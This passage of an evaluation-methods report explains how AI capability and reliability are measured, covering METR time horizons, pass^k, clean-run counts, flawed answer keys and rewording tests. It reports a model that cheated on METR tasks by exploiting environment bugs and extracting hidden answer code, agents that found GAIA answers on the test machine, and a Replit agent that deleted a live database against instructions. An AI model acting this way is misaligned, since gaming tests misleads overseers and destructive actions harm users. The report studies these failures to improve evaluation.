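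METR published revised measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

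Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other fields. Horizons for mathematics were similar, but those for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. A statement that AI is "at 12 hours" therefore needs to name the kind of work.

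The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison by cost that METR has since tried. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on AI and spending on people produce the same improvement. On a public contest to train a small language model faster, six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Cost captures partial progress better than a pass-or-fail score does, but the human data are again limited, because METR based them on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved.

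### What a higher success rate does to the horizon

METR's headline figures use a required success rate of 50%. In late 2025, on its original suite, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. We can extend the same curve to higher rates:

1. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times the 80% horizon. That is 3.42 doublings.
2. A success rate of 80% requires a margin of 1.39 logits, so each doubling of task length costs the system 1.39 / 3.42 = 0.41 logits.
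3. A rate of 95% requires 2.94 logits, or 7.3 doublings. Dividing 289 minutes by 2 to the power 7.3 gives about 2 minutes.
4. A rate of 99% requires 4.60 logits, or 11.3 doublings, which gives about 7 seconds.

The same calculation for GPT-5 starts from METR's task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% success, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025).

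| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (METR) | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% (METR) | 27 min | 25 min |
| 95% (extended curve) | about 2 min | about 4 min |
| 99% (extended curve) | about 7 s | about 29 s |

The last two rows were calculated rather than measured, and the comparison with GPT-5 is a good reason to distrust them. Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long as GPT-5's at 50% but only a quarter as long at 99%. The newer model may really have been less reliable on very short tasks, but the shape of the fitted curve is a more likely explanation.

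The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. According to a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), a system can get better at very hard tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon as a result. Success on long tasks makes the whole curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length. The 80% figure is therefore not a fully independent measurement.

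Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same slope for every model generally predicted new results better than METR's approach of fitting a separate slope to each. With a common slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, and the models rank in the same order at every success rate. Much of the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the lower rows may therefore be noise.

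METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to the January note's estimate, measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect system would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI progress, proposed a simpler model in 2025. In his model, a task is a long series of steps, and each step carries the same small risk of an error that ruins the whole attempt. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

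p = 0.5^(t / h)

Here h is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and a task half as long has a 71% chance. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32h. The 50% horizon should therefore be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every system.

The measured ratio is 5.5 for GPT-5 and almost 11 for Opus 4.5. Under Ord's model, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes instead of 27, and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes instead of 7 seconds.

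One likely reason for the mismatch is that AI is more likely to fail at some tasks than at others of the same length. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half, and Ord's model holds perfectly within each half. Across all tasks, the success rate is 80% at a length of about 14 minutes and 50% at about 87 minutes. The ratio between these lengths is 6, twice the ratio within each half.

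METR's results fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at the same task had the same result much more often than METR's curve would predict.

If every step were equally risky, users could make a system more reliable only by giving it shorter tasks, but if some tasks are much riskier than others, they may be able to learn which ones to keep for people. The ratio of 11 is uncertain, however, because it depends on the fitted slope. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a different statistical model, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten.

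### One model, three horizons

How attempts are scored can matter even more than the choice of success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

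| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

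The standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gives employers the most useful figure, because they want the work done in the permitted way. It may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. Counting them as successes mostly measures how well the model can fool the scorer.

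METR had run the tests but did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used expert judgement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. By September, its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 relied on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research (METR, 2026).

### Is 50% too low a bar?

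Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph based on 50% success does not address it at all. When others said that Mythos Preview had outgrown METR's tasks, he replied that there was plenty of room left at an 80% success rate and even more at 95%.

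METR agrees with much of this. In its January note, it says that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR defends the horizon mainly as a way to measure the rate of progress. The exact figure for any one model matters little for this, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours.

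METR also argues that horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This is reasonable but hard to check, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and no measurements exist at 99%. Even if the growth rates match, a 99% horizon could be years behind the 50% horizon.

Performance on real work provides another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. By comparison, a system with a 16-hour horizon and the same slope as Opus 4.5 should succeed on about 73% of three-hour tasks.

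Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its tasks differ from METR's. But METR's own findings support the direction of Naam's conclusion. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and AI systems did worse when the tasks were messier or when people judged the work as a whole.

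The OpenAI figures also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A manager deciding which of these jobs to hand over would learn more from those two numbers than from any single time horizon.

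## Repeated runs: testing whether success is reliable

As the invented System B showed, we can't tell from one run of a benchmark whether a system always solves the same items or may fail on any of them. We can't tell from an 80% task horizon either.

Evaluators have to run each item more than once to tell these cases apart, and many don't. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that SWE-bench (a software benchmark) and WebArena (a test of whether AI can use websites) report results from single attempts.

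### At least once, or every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that a system succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. Both are averaged across tasks, and both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

To estimate them, evaluators run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c:

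pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose a system succeeds on 6 of its 8 runs at a task. The eight runs form 28 pairs, and 15 of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56% for pass^2, but this method overestimates on average, so evaluators count pairs instead.

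### Two ways to average 90%

Two hypothetical systems could both succeed on 90% of runs, one because it has a 10% risk of failure on every item, and the other because it always solves nine items in ten and never solves the rest.

| | 10% risk on every item | Always solves nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |

If eight customers make the same request, the first system has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of serving all of them correctly. It is unreliable on every task, while the second system is dependable on a limited set of tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a less capable system with systematic failures is easier to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably, because people may have to check everything the unpredictable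 one does.

An evaluator who claims that a system is reliable at a level needs pass^k, or the per-item success rates used to calculate it. A high pass@k shows only that the system can succeed sometimes. Because pass^k is an average over items, the evaluator should also report how many of the level's items the system solves at the required success rate. If that rate is 95%, the first system meets it on none of the items and the second meets it on 90% of them.

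A pass^k figure also means little without its k. A system with a 99% chance of success on each run has a pass^8 of 92% but a pass^100 of 37%. The right k depends on how many times in a row the user needs the system to succeed.

### Customer service as a test

The measure pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer service for a shop and an airline. It tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, and can look up and change records in a database. It must follow a policy, such as rules on which orders a customer may return. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the information the task required.

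OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded on about 61% of runs on the 115 shop tasks. Its pass^8 was about 25%. That figure would have been only 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had solved the same 61% of tasks every time. The actual figure is in between, so GPT-4o must have been consistent on some tasks and erratic on others.

The customer's wording changes from run to run, so τ-bench tests a little robustness along with reliability. An agent may fail on its second attempt because the customer phrased the request differently.

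The names of the two measures are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* gives GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8", which can't be right, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts can't be lower than the chance of success in a single attempt.

Newer studies have built on pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* measures how pass^k falls as tasks get longer. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, runs each task three times and divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate. This ratio would be 0.81 and 1 for the two invented systems. It measures steadiness separately from the share of tasks a system can do, so a system that solves the same one task in a hundred every time still gets a perfect ratio. *SEATauBench* calls the ratio a measure of robustness, but in this report's terms it measures reliability.

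*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds statistical tests for each task, which are useful when developers change a system. If an update makes results steady on ten tasks and erratic on ten others, the overall pass^k might not change, but users who depend on the second ten would find the system much worse.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The broadest of these studies is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files.

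They divide reliability, in their wide sense of the word, into four dimensions that they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when conditions change.
- **Predictability** is whether its confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

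The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency is the part closest to reliability in the narrow sense. For each task, it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents averaged between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent averaging 0.87 must have succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 14% and 20% of the tasks. For an agent averaging 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%.

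The researchers had tried to prevent this variation by setting the temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Even at zero, small differences in how computers round numbers and divide work can change the result. Users often choose a higher temperature, so their systems may be less consistent.

Outcome consistency has a serious drawback as evidence for a level, because an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score on it. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 74.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.64. The first agent is more consistent mainly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

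The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges exaggerate the difference because even weak agents have high reliability scores, which leaves little room for improvement. A weak agent gets credit for failing consistently, and its robustness score compares its results under altered conditions with its own normal results.

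Comparisons between successive models are better evidence. The newest models were clearly more accurate than the ones they replaced, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

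These results replace the figures in an earlier version of the paper. The earlier formula gave an outcome consistency of zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five. The researchers also found that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file on the test computer or in copies online, and blocked access to both. The study still covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

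### How many clean runs a claim needs

Five runs can reveal that a system is erratic, but five successes don't establish that it is reliable. A system that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

A simple rule shows how much testing a stronger claim takes:

1. If the chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
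3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The exact numbers of runs are:

| Success rate to establish | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
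| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the requirement. To establish 99% with one failure, the evaluator needs about 470 runs in total.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and come from the kind of work the claim describes. Running one item 300 times supports a claim about that item only. Running 60 items five times each also gives 300 runs, but if the system always passes or always fails a given item, the repeats add no information. Zero failures would then establish a failure rate below about 5% (3/60), rather than below 1% (3/300). To support a claim about a whole level, evaluators need many different items as well as repeated runs.

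This also limits what the Princeton tests could have shown. Even an agent that solved all 26 airline tasks on every run might fail about 11% of similar tasks.

Testing alone becomes impractical at the highest standards of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same reasoning, confirming that rate by observation would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

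### When the answer key is wrong

Broken tasks can make a perfect system appear to fail, as METR warned in discussing 99% horizons. They can also hide real failures, because evaluators may mistake a real failure for an error in the answer key.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong answer keys are part of the reason nobody checks whether models are reliable on easy tasks. Developers usually stop using a benchmark when scores reach 90 or 95% and assume that the remaining errors come from bad questions.

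Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cleaned up questions from 15 old benchmarks to make what they call "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that any of them got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. For example, one question from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, contradicted itself by referring to ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

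| Benchmark | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Flaws in the benchmark caused about three quarters of the apparent failures on SVAMP, whereas nine in ten of those on Winograd were real model failures. This difference can't be seen from the scores alone.

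The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are little evidence of how today's systems perform. The method is still useful, though it misses bad questions where every model agrees with a wrong answer in the answer key. The 3/n rule also applies to a perfect score on a platinum benchmark. The simplest of these benchmarks has 150 questions, so a system that answers them all correctly may still fail up to 2% of similar questions.

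The study found both kinds of unreliability from the 90% example. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, a failure that a user could learn to expect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number. It did this 20% of the time when the result was a prime number, which is harder to guard against.

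### Two audits of coding tests

Mistakes in scoring also affect much harder benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems that engineers had already checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that demanded details the problem description had not mentioned. In one case, a solution could pass only if it contained a function with a particular name, which the description did not give.

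That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no system could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading system might have solved 97% of the sound problems.

However, some systems solved problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its reasoning drew on information about a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which had evidently been in their training data. If 31 of the leading system's successes were also on flawed problems, it solved only about 89% of the sound ones. A score of 80.9% is therefore compatible with very different levels of reliability.

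OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set were broken too. An automated review supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers identified 249.

The best pass rate on that set had reached 80.3%, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so systems must have passed some of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests check too little, which lets an incomplete solution pass. The human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks. Scoring errors can therefore make a system look either more or less reliable than it is.

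Customer service tests also contain faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Repeated runs can help find such errors, since a capable system's consistent failure on one task is a good reason to check the answer key. They don't remove the errors, however, and even a perfect system may fail a faulty task every time.

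### Can retries make an unreliable model reliable?

A developer can build a reliable system around an unreliable model by letting the model retry, checking its work or taking a vote among several runs. These methods can work very well, but only under certain conditions.

Retrying helps only if you can tell which attempts succeeded. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a programming problem and a perfect test checks each solution, three attempts give it a 97% chance. Yao and colleagues explain that pass@k suits tasks like this, where a good check is available. But suppose the test is flawed and accepts 20% of wrong solutions as well as every correct one. Each attempt then has a 70% chance of producing a correct solution that passes and a 6% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so only about 92% of accepted solutions will be correct, however many times the model tries. The weak tests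 in SWE-bench Pro would also let wrong solutions through if a company used them to check real work.

Voting doesn't require a check, but the answers have to be easy to compare. If each run has an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority of five runs is right 99.1% of the time. That would raise the pass^8 of the first invented system from 43% to 93%. The second system would stay at 90%, because it fails the same items on every run. So an erratic system can be the better choice when voting is possible, even though it is worse without voting. Voting lowers accuracy on items where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right 40% of the time on such an item, the majority of three runs is right only 35% of the time.

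Developers could also ask the model to flag its own doubtful results. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each model how confident it was after every task. On τ-bench, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to tell them apart. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to do this. A separate model or a person may be a better checker, and human review is one reason programmers can make good use of unreliable coding assistants.

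None of this helps much if the first failure does lasting damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Another attempt would not have restored the data, so for tasks like this the check has to come before the action.

Retries and votes also cost money. If a system reaches a level by taking the majority answer from five runs, its rating applies only to users who pay for all five.

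## Altered and easier tasks: testing whether success is robust

Running the same items repeatedly can show that a system is reliable, but not that it would still succeed if the items were written differently. Evaluators test this by altering the items and checking whether the results change. They can also test the system on easier tasks, because most readers will assume that a system rated at level 3 can also do tasks at levels 1 and 2.

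Evaluators can alter a test without changing what it is supposed to measure. Giving a mathematics problem new names and numbers may expose a system that has memorised the answer. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question may expose a system that favours the first option when it is unsure. Evaluators can also reword a question or add an irrelevant detail.

A more thorough approach is to write a new test to the same specification and keep it private, so that its questions can't leak into a model's training data. But scores may fall on the new test because its questions are harder. This is less likely with altered versions of old questions, because each can be compared with its original.

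### Average or worst case

Suppose a system takes a test with three levels of difficulty, and every item comes in five wordings. The required success rate is 80%.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Wording 2 | 97% | 92% | 88% |
| Wording 3 | 96% | 90% | 84% |
| Wording 4 | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Wording 5 | 94% | 81% | 66% |
| **Average** | 96% | 89% | 82% |
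| **Worst wording** | 94% | 81% | 66% |
| **Items solved in all five wordings** | 88% | 70% | 50% |

The system is at level 3 by its average score, level 2 by its score on the worst wording, and level 1 by the share of items it solves in all five wordings.

The right summary depends on how the model will be used. A shop whose customers write in their own words should look at the average, if the five wordings are typical of what customers write. A company that sends every request in one fixed wording could get results as bad as those for the worst wording, though it could also test its wording and choose a better one. A benefits office may need the strictest summary, because two people in the same circumstances should get the same decision however they describe their situation.

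Like pass^k, the two worst-case figures cannot rise as the number of attempts grows, so evaluators should report how many wordings they tried.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on all of them.

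They also made a set of problems with details that seem relevant but aren't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
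|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, while many of the smaller ones lost several points. Irrelevant details lowered scores much more, by 19 points for o1-preview and 67 for Phi-3-mini. Some models barely improved even after the researchers showed them eight solved versions of the same question without the detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

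Some of the added details are less clearly irrelevant than the size of the kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The o1 models left out the donated items, and many people might do the same. It would help to give these problems to people before counting every such answer as a failure of reasoning.

The lowest score across the 50 versions can also mislead. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, but chance alone could explain a gap that large. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The lowest score is therefore no sign that one version was especially hard. We would learn more from counting how many of the 50 versions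 of each question the model solved.

### Did the new numbers really lower the scores?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models, all fairly small open models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in performance between the original questions and the versions with new names and numbers. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

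Much of the disagreement is about how to treat the score on the original 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated that score as exact when they compared the new scores with it. But a model that would get 85% in the long run could easily get 81% or 89% on a particular set of 100 questions. The researchers accept that their results would not be significant under a method that allows for this variation.

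A non-significant result doesn't rule out a drop, since 100 questions are too few to detect a change of a few points. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the centre of the new scores. If each model had been equally likely to do better on the original or the new questions, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 2,000 times. However, the models all answered the same questions, so larger numbers in the new versions could have lowered all their scores.

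Larger numbers may also change a problem in an essential way, by taking it beyond what a school arithmetic level is meant to cover.

Długosz and colleagues found that the drop had different causes in different models. When the models wrote short programs to do the calculations, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. Microsoft's Phi-2 then showed no drop at all, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the solved examples first listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had been mixing up which number belonged to what. Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer when the examples used a new format. For two other models, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

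These causes matter to anyone who wants to use such a model, because a calculator would help with poor arithmetic but not with empty answers.

### Inferring ability from many wordings

If a system's results depend on the wording, an evaluator needs a rule for combining them. In its simplest form, the extra term that Jo and Wilson propose for wording gives this equation:

result = ability on the question + effect of the wording + random error

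They assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, so a system's average over many of them will approach its ability on that question. To estimate its accuracy on a whole benchmark, the evaluator can do the following:

1. Write many wordings of every question and run the system on all of them.
2. Average the results for each question.
3. Draw a random set of questions, as large as the original set and with repeats allowed, and average their results.
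4. Repeat step 3 many times. The middle 95% of these averages is the range of plausible values.

Step 3 draws whole questions because extra wordings of a question, like repeated runs of it, are less informative than new questions. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in all 20 wordings and the other 20 incorrectly in every wording, treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 8.

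The assumption about wording is hard to check, because nobody has a full list of the natural ways to ask a question. Evaluators have to make up a sample, often with the help of a language model, and making a skewed sample larger doesn't correct it. What counts as natural also depends on the users. Nurses and teenagers may ask the same medical question differently, so a system's ability could differ between the two groups.

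This definition of ability also measures average performance rather than the worst case. A system that succeeds 80% of the time on every wording has the same ability as one that averages 80% but ranges from 60% to 100% depending on the wording. To claim robustness, an evaluator would also need to report this spread.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 alternative wordings per question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the alternatives by up to 15 points. The original was easier for some models and harder for others, so no single correction would work. In a test of judgements about causes, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower on the alternatives.

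In a smaller check on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The same answers can produce different estimates of an ability, depending on the theory used to analyse them. Jo and Wilson analysed one set of results in four ways: as average accuracy, with item response theory, and with two models that divide ability into separate skills. In the simpler skill model, recommending films required social reasoning, so bad recommendations lowered a system's social reasoning score. The other model also included world knowledge, which could account for many of the same errors, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. An expert rating AI's social abilities could assign a different level depending on which analysis they read.

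### Have newer models become more robust?

The 2024 results suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to irrelevant details, since o1-preview lost far fewer points than GPT-4o. But o1-preview is now an old model, and Długosz and colleagues did not test the effect of irrelevant details in their retest. Work from 2026 found that newer models are sensitive to other changes.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested models on logic problems of 50 or 100 statements. The order of the statements doesn't affect the right answer, but shuffling them significantly lowered the models' performance. In some problems, the second 50 statements repeated the first 50 under different names. The models rarely detected the repetition, and did about as well on these problems as on ones with 100 different statements.

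*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tested whether models could find the smallest set of facts that was enough to explain a decision. Google's Flash-Lite found it in 16% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 58%. When the researchers added one sentence telling the models to remove any fact that the decision didn't depend on, the rates rose to 43% and 75%.

That sentence is closer to elicitation than to an inessential change, because it explains how to check the answer. Still, the task was the same both times, so two evaluators could honestly report very different success rates for Flash-Lite.

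Claude Sonnet 5, which should be stronger than Haiku 4.5, found the smallest set in only 50% of cases without the extra sentence. In 55 of the 120 cases, it replied twice in ordinary prose instead of the required format, so the harness scored it zero. It must have succeeded in 60 of the other 65 cases, or 92%. Those cases may have been easier, so 92% probably overstates its ability. But the 50% alone would make Sonnet 5 look bad at finding explanations, when most of its failures were failures to follow the format. The 50% still matters to a company whose software depends on that format.

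### Does level 3 include levels 1 and 2?

An evaluator who sees a system succeed at level 3 can safely skip the lower levels only if tasks that are harder on the scale are also harder for AI.

Lexin Zhou, who later led the work on ADeLe, tested this with colleagues in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They found that questions people considered easy were, on average, also easier for language models. But even the larger models trained to follow instructions made some errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. These models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

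Those models are several generations old, but the leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes in simple arithmetic on the platinum benchmarks described in the previous section.

### Items that stronger models get wrong

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the order one item at a time. They took six models of different sizes from the Qwen3 family, ranked them by their overall score on a benchmark, and had each model answer every item 20 times. If the benchmark measures one ability, a model should do at least as well on each item as the models ranked below it. Each item went through four steps:

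1. Count each model's correct answers out of 20, starting with the weakest model.
2. Find the closest sequence of numbers that never falls, by averaging neighbours that are out of order.
3. Measure how much worse this sequence fits the results than the actual counts do.
4. Compare the misfit with simulated items that do follow the order, and flag the item if chance would produce such a large misfit at most 5% of the time.

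One item is about the genre of *My Family*. The models' counts were 0, 0, 0, 17, 0 and 18. The closest sequence that never falls is 0, 0, 0, 8.5, 8.5 and 18, which fits the counts badly, so the researchers flagged the item. The title belongs to both a British sitcom and a 1995 film, and the question doesn't specify which.

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with six models from the older Qwen2.5 family and with a mixed group of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. These are the shares of items they flagged:

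| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The procedure may flag up to about 5% of items by chance, which could explain both 4% results but not the GPQA results, where about half of the items were out of order.

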